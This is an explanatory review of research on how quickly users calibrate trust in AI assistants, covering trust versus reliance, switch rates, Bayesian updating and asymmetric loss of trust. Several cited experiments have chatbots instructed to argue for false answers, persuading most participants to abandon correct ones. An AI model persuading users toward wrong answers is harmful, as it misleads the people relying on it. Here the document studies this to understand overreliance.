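# How fast users calibrate their trust in AI assistants, and what makes it go wrong

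## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Trust calibration means adjusting one's trust in a machine to match what the machine can do. Engineers and psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, at first in pilots, plant operators and ship crews who worked with automatic controllers. It now also matters to anyone who uses an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, which answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model (a statistical model of text). Such assistants answer some kinds of question almost without error and others badly, and a wrong answer often reads much like a right one. Someone who asks for a drug dose or a point of tax law has to decide how far to trust the reply, usually without a record of how often earlier replies were correct.

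### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the classic account of trust in machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a human being or a machine. Earlier authors had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to take a risk, and for the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these meanings using a scheme from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behavior of following the machine's answer or handing it the decision. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence, lack of time, and the effort of using the machine.

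Someone who trusts an assistant more than another person does can still rely on it less. A woman who thinks an assistant gets nine in ten tax questions right may still pay an accountant, because a wrong answer could cost her thousands. Her nephew thinks the same assistant is right about half the time, but he may paste whatever it writes into his essay because the essay is due at midnight.

Experiments also find a gap between how much people say they trust an AI and how much they rely on it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 online participants to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI offered a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. Participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only weakly (r = .25) with how often they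 went along with the AI, so differences in reported trust accounted for about 6% of the differences in reliance. People who said they knew little about the subject reported lower trust but followed the AI about as often as everyone else.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found something similar with a chatbot. It argued for the right answer in all four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In this experiment, nobody told participants which kind of chatbot they had. In a survey at the end, people whose chatbot was always wrong rated it as wrong more often than people whose chatbot was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But on the last question they had adopted its answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% in the other group. Perhaps they had a suspicion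 that was too weak to act on. Jones and colleagues also consider the reverse explanation, that people's memory of having followed the advice influenced their later ratings.

### Calibration, and why average trust cannot show it

Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and the machine's accuracy on the task. Lee and See drew it as a diagonal on a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Both cause practical problems. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

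For AI assistants, the corresponding behavioral errors are overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is an act rather than a feeling, and that it is usually unintended.

Suppose an assistant answers 20 questions, each with two possible answers. It gets 8 out of 10 right on geography and 2 out of 10 right on probability. Anna has noticed this, so she accepts every geography answer and no probability answers. Ben accepts every second answer, whatever the subject.

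| | Assistant's answers | Anna accepts | Ben accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geography, right | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Geography, wrong | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability, right | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability, wrong | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| All answers | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Overreliance (wrong answers accepted) | | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Both rely on the assistant half the time. If a researcher asks them how often it is right, both will say "about half", and both will be correct, since it got 10 of 20. Yet Anna finishes with 16 correct answers and Ben with 10, the score he could expect from tossing a coin. Ben's estimate of 50% is 30 points too low for geography and 30 points too high for probability. Only for the mixture is it accurate, and he never has to answer a mixture. (Anna still accepts the two wrong geography answers. She cannot tell which two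 they are, and accepting all ten is the best use she can make of a source that is right 80% of the time.)

More trust would not help Ben either. If a friendlier design led him to accept all 20 answers, his average trust would rise and his underreliance would disappear, but he would still have 10 correct answers.

Lee and See define resolution as how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a machine's accuracy falls from 95% to 40% and the user's trust falls only from 75 to 70, resolution is poor. They define functional specificity as the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function instead of the whole system, and temporal specificity as the degree to which trust follows changes from one moment to the next. Users of a general-purpose assistant need high functional specificity because they ask about recipes, contracts and chest pain in the same chat window.

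The difference between average trust and calibration also appears in real data. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (XAI is explainable AI, systems that show some grounds for their output), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to rate 15 AI predictions about photographs of skin lesions, each from 0 to 100. They then measured how far the ratings were from the AI's real performance. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI performed better on some sets than on others. The set a person saw explained about 6% of the variation in raw trust, but on average 31% of the variation in the distance from real performance. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed the quality of the predictions. However, much of the effect could be arithmetic, because if ratings stay around 70 whatever people see, their distance from the AI's real performance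 still changes when that performance does.

Their study used several measures of the AI's true performance, including overall accuracy, precision (the share of melanoma alarms that were real) and recall (the share of real melanomas that the AI caught). The choice of measure matters because the same person can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another. For a chatbot that answers factual questions, overall accuracy is usually enough.

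### The judge–advisor task

Most experiments on reliance use one procedure, which psychologists developed for advice between people. The participant is the "judge", who makes the decision, and an "advisor" can only recommend. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, sets out a typical trial:

1. The participant reads a problem, here the profile of a person about whom there is a yes-or-no prediction to make.
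2. The participant gives a first answer and rates their confidence in it from 1 to 7.
3. The AI's prediction appears with an explanation. As a check on careful reading, the participant has to pick out the features that the AI highlighted.
4. The participant answers again, with a new confidence rating.

The design is useful because the first answer records what the person would have said without advice. Jones and colleagues replaced step 3 with a live conversation. Their participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them for up to five minutes each with a chatbot instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false.

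The crudest measure from such a trial is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice. It includes answers that already matched before the user saw the advice. Suppose one person's first answers match the advice in 80% of cases and they never change their mind. Another person's first answers match in 50% of cases, and they switch to the advice in three out of five disagreements. Both have an agreement rate of 80%, but the second person changed 30% of their answers to match the advice and the first changed none. Researchers therefore measure how often users switch to the advisor's answer when they initially disagree with it. Those who study decision aids call this the switch fraction or switch rate, and those who study persuasion call it the persuasion rate. In the student-support experiment by Spillner and colleagues, agreement was 73% and the switch rate was 35%.

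Some people would switch answers without being persuaded, because people who are guessing sometimes guess differently the second time. Jones and colleagues correct for this with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in their first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is 0 for someone who is certain and 50% for someone who has no idea. In their first experiment, the decisive question was always one the participant had been unsure about, so the baseline averaged 40%, compared with an observed persuasion rate of 79%.

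The choice of question strongly affects how many users a chatbot persuades. In that experiment, a chatbot argued for a false answer after being right four times in a row and persuaded 96% of participants, whose average confidence on the decisive questions was 21%. In a later experiment, the researchers picked the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. After four correct answers again, the chatbot persuaded 67%. Because a persuasion rate depends on the assistant, the user and the question, rates from different studies are hard to compare without knowing how confident the users were at the start.

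When the answer is a number, researchers can measure partial movement. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the user covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A person who first forecasts sales of 100, hears advice of 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. The weight can be misleadingly large or small when the advice is close to the first forecast. With a first forecast of 100 and advice of 102, for example, a final answer of 106 gives a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases where the gap was under five units and sets weights below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This gives weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human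 expert. The paper also fits a single weight to the pooled data, which gives 0.55 for the personal AI. Changing the formula therefore changed the AI's weight by 0.14, while the AI and the expert differed by only 0.03 under the first method.

These figures measure calibration only when researchers split them by whether the advice was right. An overall switch rate of 60% could reflect excellent or terrible calibration. Researchers need to compare the switch rate after wrong advice, which shows overreliance, with the rate after right advice.

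One weakness of this procedure is that asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice. Spillner and colleagues showed half their participants the AI's prediction immediately and had the other half answer first. Those who answered first accepted wrong predictions more often. An earlier experiment by other researchers found the opposite, so the size and direction of this effect probably depend on the task.

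A bigger worry is how little the procedure resembles normal use. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a long exchange with a chatbot has no single moment when the user accepts its advice. A user may keep the structure of a draft but rewrite the sentences, or reject a recommendation but adopt its framing of the problem. Career or relationship advice may have no correct answer to score against. They suggest measuring how much of a model's text remains in the user's final version, tracking the model's influence turn by turn, and checking later whether users achieved what they wanted. Most of the firm numbers still come from questions with a known answer.

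### The speed of calibration

Calibration speed is the number of answers a user needs before their estimate of the assistant's accuracy comes within a set distance of the true figure and stays there. Only answers that the user learns were right or wrong count. Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time and a new user expects 90%. If her estimate first reaches 70% after twelve such answers and then stays between 50% and 70%, her calibration speed is twelve answers at a tolerance of ten percentage points.

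The statement has to include the tolerance because chance limits how accurate anyone's estimate can be. If a user starts with no expectations and simply counts this assistant's correct answers, after ten answers her estimate of its accuracy will be within ten percentage points of the truth only about two times in three. She needs roughly 90 answers to be 95% sure of getting that close, or about two dozen for a tolerance of 20 points. Judging whether a real user is slow therefore requires comparing her with an ideal learner, usually one who updates by Bayes' rule.

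The number of answers a user needs to become calibrated also depends on what they expect at the start. If an assistant is right 60% of the time, a user who happens to expect 60% is calibrated before seeing any answers, without having learned anything. Some users may never become calibrated. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over 15 cases in a study where participants never learned the true diagnoses.

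### Cues and their validity

Users who cannot check an answer judge it by its features, such as whether it sounds certain, cites a source, or comes in tidy paragraphs. A feature used this way is a cue, and its validity is how well it predicts whether the answer is correct. The idea goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose "lens model" describes how people use visible signs to judge what they cannot see directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) applies the model to AI systems. To judge accurately, a user needs relevant cues and has to notice them and give them the right weight.

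Calibration tends to suffer when users give a cue more weight than its validity warrants. Even a cue with no validity does no harm to users who ignore it. Suppose an assistant states 50 answers firmly and hedges another 50, and that 80% of the firm answers and 70% of the hedged ones are right. Firmness is then a valid cue, because firm answers are right ten percentage points more often. A user who believes that firm answers are right 95% of the time and hedged ones 50% expects a difference of 45 points, so she trusts the firm answers too much and the hedged ones too little. Her average expectation of 72.5% is close to the true average of 75%, so comparing the averages would again miss the error.

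As Jones and colleagues note, the assistant's recommendation is itself a cue. Users can learn its validity from the assistant's record. On a question with two options, an assistant that is right half the time gives the user no information. One that is always wrong would be as informative as one that is always right, if the user knew to pick the other answer.

### What different trust measures pick up

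Researchers can observe reliance in people's behavior, but they have to ask about trust, and how they ask affects the result. *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods in an online experiment in which 228 people made stock-market investments with a simulated AI. The methods were a single rating (such as "how much do you trust this system?"), a questionnaire with several items, and a trust game, a format from economics in which players show trust by how much they are willing to stake on a partner. Only the questionnaire detected changes in trust during the experiment, while the trust game tracked changes in reliance.

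One experiment on one task isn't conclusive, but the result is plausible because a single rating on a short scale is coarse and noisy, and averaging several items cancels some of the noise. This is a problem for the field because a single rating is the easiest thing to collect after every answer. When such ratings stay flat, the users may have learned nothing, or the scale may have been too coarse to detect what they learned. Flat ratings in one study therefore don't contradict falling trust in a questionnaire study. A change in a betting or delegation task is evidence about reliance, so it is better compared with switch rates than with attitude scores.

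The older literature offers little evidence on how trust changes over time. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reviewed the 128 most cited studies and found that 88 had measured trust only once. The studies drew their questions from 51 different sources, and 35 used items they had written themselves. The most popular questionnaire, which dates from 2000, appeared in 17 of the studies. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people and found that it measures trust and distrust as two separate things, although its designers intended it to measure only one. Its total score can therefore stay the same while both parts change. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, also draw attention to the "question-behaviour effect", in which filling in a questionnaire can change what people do next,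 including how much they depend on an AI.

Trust ratings also can't be compared directly with accuracy because the two use different units. Participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues gave the AI an average trust score of 3.22 out of 5, and the AI was right 73% of the time, but there is no way to tell whether 3.22 is too high or too low for 73%. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a percentage estimate ("how many of the next ten answers will be right?") and comparing it with the AI's actual accuracy. Such an estimate may also capture most of what a trust rating does. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, ratings of trust in a prediction and estimates of its accuracy correlated at .87, so most participants seem to have treated them as nearly the same question.

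## How much users trust an assistant at the first exchange

A new user has some idea of how often an assistant will be right before it has answered anything. This expected accuracy is the user's prior, a term from Bayesian statistics for what someone believes before seeing the evidence. It matters most in the first few exchanges, when the user has seen few of the assistant's answers.

### Where the prior comes from

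*Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviews 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and sorts the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the occasion, including how hard the task is, how serious a mistake would be and how capable the person feels. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. They can learn some of this before first using it, for example from its reputation or from experience with similar products.

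Suppose a man asks a chatbot for the first time whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. Three things make him more inclined to believe the reply: his disposition, since he has always followed his car's navigation system without checking it; his situation, since he is in pain and the pharmacy is closed; and what he has learned from his daughter, who says the chatbot helped her through a chemistry course. He can't tell from any of them how often the chatbot is right about drugs.

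*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much disposition contributes to initial trust. The researchers gave 240 American adults an AI assistant for spotting grammar errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. A script fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their propensity to trust automation, scored from 1 to 5. Before the assistant's first answer in each task, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely that answer was to be correct.

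Participants' estimates of the same assistant's accuracy on the same task were, on average, 8.4 points higher for each additional point of propensity. The difference was still 7.3 points after Biswas and colleagues adjusted for participants' AI literacy and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. Among people who gave the assistant the same chance of being right, the odds of letting it answer were about a third higher for each additional point of propensity.

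People with higher AI literacy scores expected more of the assistant, by 2.3 points for each point on the literacy scale. Knowing more about AI could also have made them wary of it, but perhaps they use AI more and have had good results with it. The study can't separate knowledge from enthusiasm. High initial expectations help users when the assistant is right 90% of the time but hurt them when it is right 30% of the time.

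Before the second and third tasks, participants had already watched the same assistant work on something else. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they expected about 3 points more at the start of the next. Part of this link could come from people who give high numbers throughout. The assistant's scripted accuracy provides a cleaner test because the order of the tasks was random. The regression by Biswas and colleagues implies that people expected only about 5 points more after a task with 90% accuracy than after one with 30%, so even a very good or very bad record on one kind of question only weakly affected expectations for the next.

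### The expectation of near-perfect machines

Research on older decision aids suggests that people often start with high expectations of machines. For *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues showed students at Cameron University slides of terrain. The students had to say whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid also gave an answer. Before they saw the aid make mistakes, the students considered it trustworthy and reliable. Users in such experiments tended to expect an aid to outperform them even when the researchers told them it was imperfect.

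Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues had compared reliance on automated and human aids a year earlier, in three experiments with nearly 275 students. Researchers credit that work with the idea of a "perfect automation schema", a tendency to assume that machines perform perfectly and to distrust them once they err. Assuming perfect performance works well enough for a pocket calculator but is more dangerous with a language model, whose accuracy varies from subject to subject.

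Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people often trust chatbots sooner and more strongly than they trust industrial machinery, and that this trust matches the system's real abilities less well. A plant operator is trained, follows standard procedures and usually knows what the controller can't do. A chatbot user can start typing without any of this, and the polite, fluent replies encourage the user to assume the system is competent. Gulati and Oliver base this argument on earlier research and present no new measurements. Researchers have to observe people's first decisions with a chatbot to find out how high trust starts.

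### Language models and people as advisors

Jones and colleagues did this in the last of their four experiments. They recruited American adults online, 263 of whom served as decision-makers. The procedure was much the same as before, except that the advisor was either a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025) or another participant. The instructions referred to both only as "an advisor". The human advisors got the same instructions as the model, and in 48% of the conversations they had to argue against their own answer.

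The decision-makers discussed five questions that they had answered with high confidence, 89% on average, although half of their answers were wrong. After each conversation, the screen showed the correct answer. Some advisors argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, and others did so on two. On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the decision-maker and was right or wrong at random.

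When the advisor disagreed on the first question, language models persuaded 83% of decision-makers to switch answers, and human advisors persuaded 50%. At that level of confidence, only about 5% would have switched by chance. The instructions had warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct. But participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so switching to a wrong one didn't lower their pay.

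It is tempting to read the gap between 83% and 50% as extra trust in AI. Although nobody had told the participants what their advisor was, 94% of those who had talked to a model correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as a person's and arrived much faster for their length. However, 53% of those who had talked to a person also thought that they had talked to an AI, and their advisors were no more persuasive than those whom decision-makers took for human. If the belief that an advisor is an AI were enough to raise reliance, it should have done so here. (The test is imperfect, because participants stated this belief only at the end, when a poor conversation could already have influenced it.)

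Much of the gap probably came from what the advisors wrote. The models used mathematics in 59% of their conversations and the human advisors in 13%. Even when assigned the correct answer, the human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall, while the models did so in 5%.

An earlier experiment in the series comes closer to isolating users' prior trust. The participants were undergraduates, and some received only a one-line hint from "The LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving reasons. At the first disagreement, about 30% of this group switched to the hinted answer, compared with about 60% to 75% in the groups that had a full conversation. Most of the persuasion at the first exchange therefore seems to depend on the conversation, and a smaller part on who gives the advice.

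Still, 30% is a high rate of giving up an answer on a bare assertion. Someone who is 90% sure of her answer to a two-option question should give it up on an assistant's word alone only if she expects the assistant to be right more than 90% of the time. If the students meant their confidence ratings literally, about three in ten acted as though they expected that level of accuracy.

### Whether trust starts high and is then lost

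Jones and colleagues conclude that users start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors, rather than gaining trust as they see successes. Their planned test compared persuasion rates on the first and last questions for advisors who had been right four times in a row. The models' rate rose from 83% to 90%, which was not statistically significant, and the human advisors' rate went from 50% to 51%.

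The researchers acknowledge that the starting figure in this comparison was too high. On the first question, about 80% of the advisors who disagreed were arguing for the right answer, which is generally easier to argue for, but on the last question only half were. The researchers therefore made a second, exploratory comparison, taking the starting figure only from the groups in which the first answer was equally likely to be right or wrong. The table shows what share of decision-makers the advisors persuaded when the two disagreed.

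| Advisor | First question, no record yet | Last question, after four right answers | Last question, after two right and two wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 74% | 90% | 55% |
| Person | 50% | 51% | 45% |

On these figures, reliance on the models rose 16 points after a perfect record and fell 19 points after a mixed one, which suggests that users can both gain and lose trust. However, the rise was only just statistically significant (p = .04), and it was not significant when the researchers used all the first disagreements as the baseline and adjusted for whether the advisor was right. Reliance also had little room to rise, because an advisor that starts at 83% can gain at most 17 points. There is strong evidence that reliance on the models began high, but only weak evidence that a good record adds nothing to it.

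A good record made almost no difference for the human advisors. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so treat its past as a better guide to its future. Or the human advisors may have lost the benefit of a good record by explaining correct answers badly. The false statements in their conversations fit the second explanation, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

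High initial reliance would do less harm if users could recognize wrong answers. On the last question, the models persuaded 78% of decision-makers when the models were right and 63% when they were wrong. For human advisors, the figures were 65% and 33%. The difference between the two kinds of advisor could be due to chance, but the 63% is striking because these decision-makers had started with the correct answer and had been highly confident in it.

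An experiment from January 2024 helps test whether people place special trust in text from a language model. The researchers asked 199 Americans three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, an illustrated encyclopedia of an imaginary world. Each question came with a recommended answer attributed to "an AI-assistant". For half the participants, ChatGPT had written the recommendation. The others saw a "featured snippet", a web page extract that Google displays above its search results. Participants didn't know which source they had, and they won or lost five cents on each answer.

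After the first recommendation, and before any feedback, average trust was 5.04 out of 7 for the ChatGPT text and 4.99 for the snippet. Participants also followed the two sources about equally often. The test was a little imprecise, since 23% of participants admitted looking for answers elsewhere, but it suggests that the wording of a language model's paragraph doesn't increase trust by itself, at least with the ChatGPT of the time.

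This result is compatible with the 83% that Jones and colleagues found. The 2024 experiment compared two kinds of AI output, not a model with a person, and its participants read a fixed text that they couldn't question. Like the one-line hints, it suggests that live conversation is the main reason models persuade so many people at the first exchange. Its participants' trust also started high and then fell, from an average of about 5 out of 7 to 3.5 by the end, when every participant had seen the assistant make one or two mistakes in three questions.

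### Stated distrust and actual reliance

Users who say they distrust an assistant may still follow it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants used a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and they saw the correct answer each time. In the final survey, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Yet 61% of them had adopted its answer on the fifth question, compared with a chance baseline of about 40%.

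People can rely heavily on an assistant they don't trust much. Suppose a woman expects an assistant to be right 60% of the time. She may well tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI. But when she has no idea about a two-option question, she does better to follow the assistant, because her own guess will be right only half the time. A general question about trust in AI leaves out this comparison. Biswas and colleagues found that people handed over more questions when they thought the assistant was accurate, and fewer when they felt confident in themselves. Jones and colleagues likewise found that every ten points of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of switching by about a fifth.

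This reasoning doesn't excuse the participants who followed a chatbot after its first four answers were all wrong. They had good reason to do the opposite of what it recommended. Perhaps the fifth argument seemed sound, and they gave too little weight to its source.

People can also express more trust in an AI without relying on it more. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision by text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another person, and the rest got no advice. The researchers truthfully told those who chatted whether their advisor was an AI or a person. Participants rated the model far more trustworthy than the human advisors, by 0.92 standard deviations. But donations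 averaged £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

One reason may be that the two kinds of advisor recommended much the same thing. When they suggested an amount, the models' average was £36.70 and the people's was £35.90, so even participants who followed the advice exactly would have given about the same amount. The decision also had no correct answer, and what participants intended to give before the chat strongly predicted what they gave afterward. Trust in an advisor's accuracy matters less for such a decision than for a question about physics. The ratings also came after the conversation, so they reflect how the models behaved as well as what participants had expected of them.

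Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how often users' stated trust in an assistant differs from their reliance on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, points out that chat records show what users say next but little about their beliefs or later decisions. A user who types "thanks" may follow the advice, check it with a doctor or forget it.

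## How trust changes after each right or wrong answer

A user who learns whether an answer was right can adjust her expectation of the assistant's accuracy. Under Bayes' rule, the more firmly she held that expectation, the less she should change it.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose a user expects an assistant to be right 80% of the time, either because a friend once praised it or because she has used a similar product for years. A wrong answer should lower her estimate more in the first case. Statisticians express how firmly she holds her belief as a number of imaginary past answers, n₀. If n₀ is 10, she reasons as though she had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. She adds each real answer to this tally, and her new estimate is the share of right answers in it. After one real answer, her estimate falls to 8 out of 11 (73%) if the answer was wrong, or rises to 9 out of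 11 (82%) if it was right.

This is the Beta–Binomial model. Its name comes from the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely the user considers each possible accuracy, and the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of right answers. The size of a single step follows from the tally. Before answer number t, the tally holds n₀ + t − 1 answers, and the share of right ones is the current belief. The new answer increases the total to n₀ + t. With an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this gives:

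new belief = [(n₀ + t − 1) × current belief + outcome] ÷ (n₀ + t)

which simplifies to

new belief = current belief + (outcome − current belief) ÷ (n₀ + t)

Each answer therefore moves the belief part of the way toward 0 or 1, and later answers move it less than early ones. A surprising answer moves it further than an expected one. The user who starts at 80% loses 7 percentage points after a wrong first answer and gains only 2 after a right one, although both count equally in her tally. The order of the answers doesn't affect her final belief, which depends only on the total numbers of right and wrong answers.

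The benchmark assumes that the user learns every outcome and that the assistant's accuracy stays the same. Developers often replace the model behind a chatbot, so users may be right to give old results less weight.

### How far real users move

Biswas and colleagues compared people with this benchmark in the experiment described earlier. The scripted assistant was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, depending on the task, and each task had ten questions. After every question, participants saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, then estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be right. Chatbot users rarely find out the correct answer so quickly, or after every question.

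To measure how firm each person's prior was, the researchers also asked participants before each task what they would believe if the assistant's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. In the Beta–Binomial model, the gap between these two beliefs is 1/(n₀ + 1). The user in the example would reply 82% and 73%, a gap of 9 points, which implies a prior worth ten observations. Someone who replied 90% and 60% would have a prior worth only about two.

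Biswas and colleagues then compared each actual change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribed. The slope was 0.52, whereas it would be 1 if people followed the rule. Participants usually moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribed, which psychologists call conservative updating. The pattern was similar in all three tasks. Looser criteria for accepting hypothetical replies gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

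Biswas and colleagues compared each participant's change in trust with the change implied by her own replies to hypothetical questions. A stubborn participant who says that one answer would hardly change her mind, and then hardly changes it, therefore counts as a good Bayesian. The slope means that people changed their minds about half as much as their own replies implied. Part of the shortfall could be a statistical artifact, because replies to hypothetical questions are noisy, and noise in the predicted change pulls the slope toward zero. Under the strictest rule, which excluded replies that made no sense in the model, the researchers could use only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials, so many participants may have found the questions hard.

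Small differences in step size can greatly change how long calibration takes. Suppose the user with a prior of 80%, worth ten observations, gets an assistant that is right 30% of the time. Her prior counts as eight right answers out of ten. After ten more answers, three of them right, a Bayesian would have 11 right out of 20 and expect 55% accuracy. A user who takes half the Bayesian step from her current belief after each answer would expect about 66%. The table shows how both beliefs change on average.

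| Answers seen | Bayesian expects | Half-step user expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 65.6% |
| 30 | 42.5% | 55.2% |
| 90 | 35.0% | 46.0% |
| 1,000 | 30.5% | 35.0% |

The Bayesian comes within five points of the truth after 90 answers, while the half-step user needs about 1,000. Halving the step makes this take about eleven times as long because the steps keep shrinking. The Bayesian's error is inversely proportional to her tally, so cutting it from 50 points to 5 requires a tenfold increase in the tally, from 10 to 100. The half-step user's error is inversely proportional to the square root of her tally, so the same reduction requires about a hundredfold increase.

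This calculation extrapolates far beyond the study, in which each task ended after ten answers. Real users might take larger steps after a long run of errors, or stop using the assistant well before the thousandth answer. The result also depends on measuring each step from the user's own belief, whereas Biswas and colleagues measured it from the belief a Bayesian would hold at that point. Someone who always moved half as far as this Bayesian would cover only half the distance and stop at 55%, however many answers she saw. This seems unlikely, because the assistant would keep making more errors than she expected.

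### Why errors move trust more than successes

Engineers have long observed that people lose trust in a machine faster than they gain it. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after each of its two faults. Failures were rare in such experiments, so *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) examined what happens when failures are common.

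In one study, 75 adults viewed 150 pictures for two seconds each. They later saw 40 pairs of pictures and chose the familiar one in each pair. After their first choice, an algorithm recommended the left or right picture, and they chose again. The screen then showed whether their final choice was correct, so they could work out whether the algorithm had been right. Finally, they rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

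| First choice | Algorithm | Final choice | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust by two to four times as much as right advice raised it. When participants' first and final choices were both correct, trust fell 3.7 points after wrong advice and rose 1.2 after right advice, a ratio of about three. A Bayesian who expects high accuracy would show the same asymmetry, so it need not be a bias against failure. If she believes the assistant is right 75% of the time, a wrong answer lowers her estimate by three times as much as a right answer raises it. By the end, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. If we read the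 trust scale as a percentage, which is a strong assumption, the asymmetry is about as large as Bayes' rule predicts.

The final ratings also show that participants learned to tell better algorithms from worse ones. Laboratory participants took about nine minutes on average to complete the 40 trials.

Other differences in the table are harder to justify. When participants' first choice was right, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and by 3.7 if they ignored it. The algorithm made the same mistake in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't justify the difference. Yang and colleagues attribute it to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Another explanation is that people who followed the advice trusted the algorithm more to begin with, so their trust had more room to drop. The researchers also found that right advice raised trust more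 when the participant's own first choice had been wrong.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) also reports that, in prediction tasks, trust generally rose as users saw that the AI was accurate. Trust dropped after users had trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone. They also did worse on the next task. These analyses were exploratory, but they are consistent with the idea that a mistake affects trust more when it has hurt the user's results.

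Testing whether people give failures extra weight requires a model that already includes the Bayesian asymmetry. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) provides one. It keeps the tally but lets successes and failures count for different amounts. Each success adds a weight wₛ to the success side, each failure adds a weight w_f to the failure side, and predicted trust is the success side's share of the total. If both weights are 1, the model is the same as the Beta–Binomial model.

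Unequal weights have a consequence that slow learning does not. If the machine is right a share r of the time, trust eventually settles at

r × wₛ ÷ [r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f]

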